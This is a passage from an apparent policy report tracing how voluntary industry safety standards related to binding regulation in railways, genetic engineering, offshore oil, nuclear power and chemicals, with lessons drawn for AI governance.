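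The Act could safely leave out a coupler design because the industry had already settled on one. It gave the American Railway Association ninety days to set a standard coupler height. If the association failed, the ICC had to set one by July 1894. The association met its deadline, and the ICC adopted the association's figure in June 1893. This arrangement used the industry's knowledge without letting the industry delay the rule.

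Railways still missed the main deadline. Only 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898, and the ICC extended the deadline to August 1900. By June 1903, according to *Railway Equipment*, 98.5% of locomotives and cars had automatic couplers. Companies needed more than seven years to convert even with the threat of penalties, although Haines had predicted that they would do so sooner than any law was likely to require.

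### Did coupling become safer?

*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history written for the railway regulator that succeeded the ICC, reprints yearly casualty figures for trainmen. The rates below are those casualties divided by the number of trainmen at work.

| Year | Coupling deaths | Coupling injuries | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
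| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1895 | 189 | 6,077 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1898 | 182 | 5,290 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by about three-quarters between 1893 and 1901. More than half of that fall came after 1898, while railways were converting the last third of their cars. A late drop would be expected when trains mix old and new couplers, because the last conversions removed most of the remaining joints that involved an old one.

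Aldrich finds that American trainmen's death rate from coupling fell by a third between 1895 and 1901, while their death rate from all causes rose from 6.45 to 7.35 per thousand. Because railway work was not becoming safer in general, the couplers probably caused much of the fall in coupling deaths.

The law's effect is harder to isolate. Coupling deaths fell from 310 to 181 in the year after the Act passed, but its deadline was still more than three years away and an economic depression had reduced traffic. Deaths rose again for a time after 1902. McDonald repeats a suggestion from a trade journal that better reporting of accidents hid some of the improvement.

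### Biologists stop their own experiments

In genetic engineering, the researchers themselves warned that their work could be dangerous. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

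Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but researchers appear to have respected it.

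About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Some thought any restriction was an attack on scientific freedom. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, helped the organisers win agreement by proposing weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which would reduce the danger if someone made a mistake. Lawyers also helped by explaining how much researchers and their universities might have to pay if somebody became ill. The meeting decided to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to continue to put off the most dangerous ones.

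NIH turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. They had two scales:

- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those for the deadliest diseases.
- Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain whose inability to survive outside the laboratory tests had confirmed.

The NIH guidelines set minimum levels for each permitted experiment, one for the security of the room and one for how weakened the bacteria had to be. In some cases, a researcher could use a less secure room if the bacteria were weaker. NIH could withdraw funding from an institution that broke the guidelines, so they were binding in practice for most universities. Private companies that took no NIH money could ignore them.

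### Cambridge decides for itself

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its scientists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a group of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil businessman, but no molecular biologists.

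The board heard scientists argue both sides for several months. In January 1977 it concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra protections, including the use of weakened bacteria in all P3 experiments. The council made these rules law in February. They applied to everyone in the city, including private companies, which the NIH guidelines had not covered.

People without scientific training decided in about seven months how much risk their city should accept. They could work quickly because NIH had already written the technical rules. But the rules did not settle whether the research should take place in a crowded city at all, which was the residents' question, and scientists had not planned to consult the residents.

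Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977. Most would have extended the NIH guidelines to private companies, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the research. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. Scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill that autumn, and no bill passed.

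NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. By then researchers had some direct evidence. In one set of tests, they put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the virus far less infectious in this form than on its own.

### Foresight or a narrow question?

Berg defended Asilomar in a 2008 *Nature* article, arguing that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem early and accepting limits on their own work. The research continued, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it. He also thought the timing was fortunate because most of the scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions, and he warned that agreement would be much harder once companies dominated a field.

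Susan Wright, a historian of science, was more critical in *Molecular Politics* (1994). The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. She argued that this reduced a debate about the purposes of a new technology to a question of how to contain bacteria in a laboratory, which molecular biologists could answer themselves. Kennedy had similarly complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private.

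Wright also doubted that new evidence alone explained the weaker rules. Biologists feared regulation and foreign competition, and a biotechnology industry was forming. Participants at Falmouth had mainly discussed whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic. Other questions, such as the risk to laboratory workers and the use of other organisms, were less settled, but advocates of looser rules presented the result as general reassurance.

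The two readings concern different questions. On laboratory safety, the early agreement did well because it began with strict rules and had a committee that could relax them as evidence arrived. A statute might have preserved the precautions of 1976 long after most of them had become unnecessary. But the absence of an epidemic doesn't show that scientists were entitled to choose the questions, or that they would have responded as well to evidence that their work was more dangerous than they had thought. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests genetic engineering as a possible model for AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. Berg's warning about companies is a reason for caution about this comparison, since private developers build most advanced AI.

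### An oil standard that stayed voluntary

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain responded by requiring each operator to show the regulator how it would control the dangers of its own installation. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the American agency then responsible for offshore drilling, mostly checked equipment against a list. In 1991 it proposed that companies also manage safety as a whole, including training, maintenance and how they handled changes to equipment or procedures.

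The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, offered to write a standard for this and published Recommended Practice 75 in 1993. It recommends that operators analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train workers, investigate accidents and audit their own programmes. MMS decided to see how well companies would follow it voluntarily. Most large operators said they had adopted safety programmes, but the agency had no power to punish a company that wrote a programme and mostly did not follow it.

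MMS returned to the idea of a binding rule in 2006. In June 2009 it proposed to require only four parts of such a programme: hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance and management of changes. The industry objected even to this, and BP wrote to the agency that September that voluntary programmes had been very successful.

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and the device meant to seal the well in an emergency didn't work.

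The government made Recommended Practice 75 compulsory in October 2010, less than six months after the explosion. It incorporated the whole document by reference, including the parts that MMS had left out of its 2009 proposal, and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. The early agreement had helped delay a binding rule for seventeen years, but after the disaster it let regulators act much faster than they could have without a written standard.

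An earlier mandate might not have prevented the blowout. BP had its own safety management system, and an agency with few inspectors might have accepted good paperwork as proof of compliance. But a binding rule would have given MMS a reason to check how BP and its contractors handled last-minute changes to the well, which investigators later criticised.

### The lobbyist that wrote the standards

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate the disaster. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), concluded that API could not reliably write drilling safety standards because it was also the industry's principal lobbyist. API had an interest in keeping regulation cheap and needed the support of member companies with very different safety records. The commission found that API's standards therefore tended to reflect a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet easily.

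This also affected the law, because the government had incorporated many API standards into its regulations by reference. MMS lacked the money and expertise to write better ones, and it collected billions of dollars in revenue from the drilling it regulated. Incorporating standards by reference normally saves an agency work, but it had made MMS dependent on API, which opposed regulation.

The commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute, separate from API's lobbying, to inspect companies and share what it learned. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside API. Regulators strengthened the compulsory programme in 2013 by giving all workers the authority to stop unsafe work and requiring independent auditors to lead the audits.

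### When did agreement lead to a law?

Railway managers and oil companies both argued that their voluntary standards made a law unnecessary. The railways lost that argument in less than six years, partly because coupling killed and injured men every week, so the ICC could publish the totals and Coffin could describe the victims. Major blowouts are rare, so a weak offshore standard could look successful for years. Just seven months before the explosion, BP could still defend voluntary programmes with good statistics.

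Some railways also stood to gain from a law. A company that had paid for new couplers got little benefit until other companies changed theirs, and a law would make them do it. Yet Haines opposed compulsion, which suggests that this shared interest would not have produced a law without Coffin and his allies. An oil company gained much less from better safety management on a competitor's rig, at least until a disaster led the government to suspend deepwater drilling for everyone.

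The biologists' guidelines weakened the case for a federal law, because most researchers already had to follow them and the danger had begun to look smaller. Cambridge, however, strengthened the guidelines and made them local law. The city had a mayor who wanted to act and residents who lived close to the laboratory, while the national campaign faced organised scientists and fading public concern. As in the forestalling model, the same standard could satisfy one group and leave another still willing to campaign.

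The railways also faced a deadline, after which the ICC would have had to set the coupler height itself. MMS accepted Recommended Practice 75 but set no deadline for companies to prove that it worked, so the industry could keep asking for more time.

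## How did nuclear power set its standards before and after Three Mile Island?

Before 1979, the American government and its engineers settled reactor safety standards largely among themselves, until campaigners made them defend those standards in public. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year, the companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Researchers often cite INPO as a success for self-regulation, but it has always worked alongside a government agency that can close a plant.

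### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear weapons programme, to promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010), concludes that these three jobs were incompatible within one agency. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, called unnecessary regulation "our great hazard".

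Engineers knew too little about reactors to write universal standards, so the AEC judged each application separately and let companies start building before they had answered every safety question. It relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactivity if the core melted. But companies soon ordered much larger reactors and wanted to build them closer to cities. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that a melted core might break through the containment of a large reactor, which meant that public safety depended mainly on preventing a meltdown.

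### What emergency cooling has to do

A reactor still produces heat after its chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. By a common approximation, a reactor that has run for a year gives off about 6% of its full-power heat one second after it shuts down, 3% after a minute and 1% after an hour. A plant that supplies a billion watts of electricity produces roughly three billion watts of heat, so an hour after shutdown its core still gives off about 30 million watts.

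If a large pipe breaks, the normal cooling water escapes. The emergency core cooling system must then flood the core within a minute or so, before the cladding, the thin metal tube around the uranium fuel, overheats. Cladding normally stays at about 600°F. As it gets hotter, it swells and may burst. At around 2,000°F it also begins to react quickly with steam, which releases more heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle.

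Manufacturers had designed emergency cooling systems mostly with simplified computer calculations. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at an AEC site in Idaho checked the calculations with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water, but steam pressure kept it away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

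The tests showed that the calculations could be badly wrong, and the AEC had little else to rely on. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, however, so the tests didn't show that real systems would fail. The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and withheld the results even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling, which included a maximum cladding temperature of 2,300°F.

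### How outsiders found the disagreement

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, came to the subject through a licensing dispute over a reactor near Boston. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel tell the story in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of a 1974 book that openly sympathises with the group. UCS's main organiser, Dan Ford, was an economics graduate in his twenties. Its main technical expert, the physicist Henry Kendall, later admitted that he had at first been unsure of basic differences between the two main reactor types. In July 1971 they held a press conference about the Idaho tests, and two national television networks reported it that evening.

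Kendall and Ford could challenge the AEC without knowing as much as it did, because they only had to find a weak step in its argument. The interim criteria assumed that the core would keep its shape during an accident. But in experiments at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. Kendall calculated from this data that about 85% of the rods might swell enough to block at least 70% of a cooling channel. An Oak Ridge manager told the AEC that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. The AEC had stopped funding the experiments in the month it published the criteria.

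To avoid repeating the argument over every new plant, the AEC called a national hearing, which opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which UCS did the technical work. The AEC wouldn't let the coalition compel witnesses to appear. But when the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency released internal memos that revealed widespread doubts among its staff.

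The AEC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were unwilling to argue in public. In a 1972 letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, they asked that the public receive their advice only in written consensus reports. Such reports are useful to an agency that needs a decision, but outsiders can't learn from them how many members had doubts or what the doubts were.

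Under questioning, the AEC's own experts disagreed with its official position:

- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who led the branch that studied the performance of reactor systems, had warned before the criteria came out that the calculations were too uncertain to be a basis for licensing.
- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the criteria, said that a 20% change in one variable could turn an acceptable result into a meltdown. Other witnesses put the uncertainty in that variable at least that high. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben but conceded that Lauben understood the subject better.
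- Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge read out the names of 28 colleagues who, he said, shared his concerns.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that AEC headquarters had inhibited free discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports, partly to avoid questions from the public.

Rosen lost his post as the hearing began, and Haire lost his after he testified. The AEC's technical agreement had therefore been partly an agreement among managers. UCS did few experiments itself, and its most useful contribution was to question specialists where their superiors couldn't edit the answers. Not all of those specialists opposed nuclear power. Walker and Wellock note that laboratory scientists shared some of UCS's reservations without endorsing its more alarming language.

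### What the hearings changed

The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. At the end of 1973 the AEC issued a final rule with five requirements for an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water:

1. The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F.
2. Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
3. The reaction with steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
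4. The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
5. The system must be able to remove heat for as long as the fuel needs it.

The rule also required companies to make cautious assumptions in their calculations, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate. Walker and Wellock call the changes from the interim criteria small but important. Campaigners had wanted much more. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the government's refusal to close twenty plants or reduce their power.

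Later experiments mostly supported the engineers who had expected emergency cooling to work. From 1978 researchers in Idaho deliberately drained cooling water from a small working reactor, and its core stayed much cooler than the cautious calculations predicted. In 1988 the government let companies use more realistic calculations. But nobody could have known this in 1971, partly because the AEC had neglected the research. Between 1965 and 1968 it diverted or failed to spend $12 million of the money Congress had provided for reactor safety studies, or 8.5% of the total. UCS's claim that evidence was missing was better supported than its description of how a catastrophe would unfold.

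Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a separate agency. The hearings had damaged the AEC's reputation, as had disputes over radiation limits, hot water from power plants and waste disposal. But President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted faster licensing. Critics who wanted stricter regulation and companies that wanted quicker decisions could both support the change.

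### The accident nobody had concentrated on

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second Three Mile Island reactor, and cooling water drained out through it. The control panel didn't clearly show this. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but operators misread the situation and sharply reduced its flow. About half the core melted before anyone understood what had happened.

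The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But conflicting official statements frightened people, and about 144,000 left the area. For the first time, polls found that more Americans opposed new reactors than supported them.

The AEC, the industry and the core cooling campaigners had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and this small mechanical fault damaged the reactor because people responded to it badly. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The hearings had improved an equipment standard, but everyone involved had paid much less attention to training, control rooms and sharing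 experience between plants.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The commission reported in October 1979 that the main problems were with people and organisations, not equipment. It criticised the NRC for concentrating on compliance with detailed rules, and said the industry had to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities had already announced plans for an institute to do this, and it opened in Atlanta in December as INPO.

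Utilities had strong reasons to cooperate. The NRC had suspended new operating licences and didn't issue another for full power until August 1980. It also tightened its requirements for operators and put at least two resident inspectors at each site. Government regulation grew alongside INPO, so INPO didn't prevent binding rules.

### How INPO works

The title of the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO has no legal power over its members, so it gets them to act in other ways:

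1. INPO writes performance objectives for a plant and guidelines on how to meet them.
2. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits for about two weeks. It watches people work as well as checking equipment and records. Visits usually come about every two years, or sooner at a plant that worries INPO.
3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
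4. INPO's president shows these ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly must face the people whose businesses it endangers.
5. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together, receives the evaluations and takes the ratings into account in its premiums.
6. If private pressure fails, the NRC can fine the company or close the plant.

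INPO's objectives can be vague. One from 1985 was that managers should monitor and assess activities to improve performance in every aspect of running the plant. OSHA could never have enforced that in court, as its experience with grain dust showed. INPO can use it because experienced operators judge whether managers are doing it and give detailed examples when they aren't. The method depends on frankness, which is INPO's reason for keeping its reports confidential. Campaigners later sued to see them.

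### Peach Bottom

The most serious known test of this system was at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a long letter to the company's board in January 1988. John Austin, the company's chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC that month.

INPO found clear evidence of declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the company's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". Pate met the company's two top executives privately in April 1986. INPO returned early that October and raised the rating only to a 4.

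None of this was enough. Six contract engineers the company had hired to make the operators more professional tried to tell managers what they saw in the control room. When that failed, they went to the NRC, which confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty and that their supervisors knew. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. It testified that the behaviour was pervasive and had gone on for some time (NRC, 1988).

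INPO was more effective after the shutdown. It formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery, and Pate told a committee of the board that the underlying problem was at the company's headquarters. The company's executives continued to blame the plant. In September the NRC's chairman gave them the "strongest tongue-lashing" a spokesman said he had ever heard from him, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5.

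In December Pate insisted on seeing the company's own investigation. The documents made a stack about seven inches thick, with no written summary. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and at least one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate wrote to the board that the situation was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He pointed out that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. INPO asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin and the chief executive left within months.

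The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

Rees admires INPO, but he likens the NRC to a gorilla in the closet that INPO seldom has to let out. Peach Bottom supports the comparison. INPO identified the management problem more than two years before the shutdown, and its inspectors understood the company well. But its private warnings had little effect on unwilling executives until the NRC cut off their income from the plant. INPO's letter to the board probably helped to get those executives replaced, which the NRC's order had not done.

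### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO was founded. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Output also rose and workers' radiation exposure fell, according to government figures.

| Year | Output as a share of the maximum possible | Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor (person-rem) |
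|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% | About 790 |
| 1990 | 66% | About 330 |
| 2000 | 88% | About 120 |

Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with companies that stayed out. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes a 1998 MIT model that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. That result depends on how the model separates INPO's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

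After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training and studied accident reports more systematically. Many reactors were new in 1980, and their operators learned from experience. Workers' radiation exposure also started unusually high because they were installing equipment that the NRC had demanded after the accident. Several weak or expensive plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average among those that remained.

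Economics probably explains much of the later rise in output. In the late 1990s many states exposed power plants to competition, and a few companies bought reactors from smaller owners. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance. Output is also only an indirect measure of safety. A well-run plant seldom has to shut down, but a careless company can also keep output high by running a reactor that should be shut down for repairs.

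In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. INPO probably deserves substantial credit for better training and the exchange of experience, which were its main work and the industry's main weaknesses in 1979, but the figures don't show how large its share was.

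### Is INPO too close to the regulator?

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), an attack on the NRC by the watchdog group POGO, counted 62 high-priority safety questions since 1984 and found that the agency had closed 33 of them without requiring any improvement. Some of those decisions may have been right, since further study can show that a risk is small. But if the NRC yields easily to the industry, INPO loses the threat of NRC action that backs its private warnings.

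In a law signed in 1983, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training nuclear workers. The agency responded with a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. Public Citizen, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993 but continued to accept accreditation under INPO's industry-designed system as a way to comply.

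The relationship between the NRC and INPO has become more important again. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the plans by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's assessments far more intrusive than the NRC's. But new reactor companies have been slow to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If the NRC inspects less because INPO is strict, it could be leaving more of the oversight to a body that new companies can refuse to join.

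### What can AI companies learn from this?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They conclude that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both, and that similar bodies could apply frontier developers' expertise and money to new risks without overburdening companies. Five of their recommendations are for industry bodies and two are for national regulators.

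Aviation has a similar division of labour to nuclear power. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed a team that used accident data to choose voluntary safety measures. The FAA says that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% over the following decade, though new aircraft and better navigation equipment must have contributed. Throughout, the FAA could ground an aircraft or an airline. Both industries are therefore better evidence for using voluntary bodies to supplement a regulator than to replace one.

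INPO also had a common insurer, which AI developers lack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the leading developers, to cover catastrophic risks. Trout doubts that companies would create it unless governments required them to buy such insurance. He works for an AI insurance company, although it didn't fund his research. An insurer would also need to tell careful developers from careless ones. INPO could recruit inspectors who had run reactors for years and largely agreed on what good operation looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to recognise a dangerous model.

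*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history, including military history, to AI. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and is developing quickly in an uncertain direction. Hatz replies that a nuclear policy can be instructive even if it wouldn't work for AI, because the reason it would fail is useful to know. INPO is a good example. In INPO's early years, American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show one another their mistakes without helping a rival. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector visiting from another company might learn how to make models more capable as well as safer.

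## Did the chemical industry's own standards work after Bhopal?

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped over the city. The systems that should have cooled, neutralised or burned the gas were switched off, under repair or too small. Thousands of people died within days, and some estimates of the eventual toll reach 20,000. The plant's majority owner, the American company Union Carbide, also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent about 135 people to hospital.

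Chemical companies responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. Meanwhile, the US government created a public register of toxic releases and then a binding rule on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks from chemical equipment.

### Why disclosure came first

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. The Act set up local committees to plan for chemical emergencies and made companies tell the committees which dangerous substances they stored. It also created the Toxic Release Inventory, a register in which manufacturers report each year how much of each listed chemical they released. A plant with at least ten full-time workers had to report any listed chemical if it made or processed at least 25,000 pounds in a year, or used at least 10,000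 pounds in other ways.

Unions and neighbourhood groups had won right-to-know laws in Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983, so Congress had models to follow. It took the register's first list of chemicals from lists that New Jersey and Maryland already used. Congress also avoided the hardest technical questions, because a company can report a release before anyone has agreed how much is safe or how to reduce it.

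The register affected companies quickly. In June 1988, just before the first reports were due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the government published the first figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their reported releases more than others in their industries. But companies estimate their own releases, so some early reductions may have come from changes in their calculations.

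### How engineers' guidance became a binding rule

The process safety rule came more than seven years after Bhopal. American chemical engineers set up a centre for process safety in 1985 and began to publish guidance. After the accident at Institute, West Virginia, OSHA inspected one process unit at each of 40 plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures* reports that OSHA concluded inspectors had to examine how a plant was managed as well as its physical condition.

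In January 1990 API, the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 750, on managing process hazards. By then an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers, and OSHA had begun to write a rule. OSHA published the proposed rule on 17 July 1990, twelve days after another accident near Houston killed 17. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* observed that many plants already followed much of the proposal as accepted engineering practice, and that the rule would give those practices the force of federal law.

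The final rule covers all eleven subjects in API's Recommended Practice 750, including analysing hazards, writing operating procedures, training workers, maintaining critical equipment, reviewing changes before making them and investigating accidents. An appendix to the rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, refers employers to the API document and to guides from the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade association. The rule also requires equipment to comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Voluntary committees write most of these practices.

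Engineers had supplied most of the method. Congress and OSHA made it enforceable, and their main additions concerned the people involved. Employers must consult workers and their representatives about hazard analyses, according to the current text in eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations. Congress had required this in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. The rule also gave employers duties towards contractors and stopped them from using trade secrecy to withhold information from the people who analyse hazards.

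The 1990 amendments gave OSHA a year to finish its rule, which came out about three months late, in February 1992. That June OSHA suspended four of the rule's provisions, including those on maintenance and contractors, while it considered whether companies needed more time. OSHA's *Stay of effective date for 29 CFR 1910.119(f), (h), (j), (l) lifted* (1992) records that the agency decided in August that they didn't. API's offshore drilling standard, which had no such deadline, stayed voluntary far longer.

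The amendments also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule to protect people who live near chemical plants. The agency completed the rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, in 1996.

### What Responsible Care asked of companies

The CMA adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions.

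*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry worried about its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accidents hurt careful companies too. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the association also wanted to avoid costly government intervention. Its standards came too late to stop the right-to-know law and didn't stop the process safety rule.

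Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which covered:

- emergency planning with the local community
- pollution prevention
- process safety
- workers' health and safety
- transport and distribution
- the safety of products after sale

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. A company could meet it by redesigning a production line or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

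### Who checked?

For years, each member company assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had expelled none for this by the time of King and Lenox's study. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, inspected nuclear plants itself and had the backing of a government regulator.

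To test the programme, the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer and environmental organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policy. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those answered every question, although the programme required members to make such policies public. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

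The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but reviewers examined management systems and did not look for legal violations. In June 2002 it approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Outsiders now checked members regularly, but the main penalty was still losing membership. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

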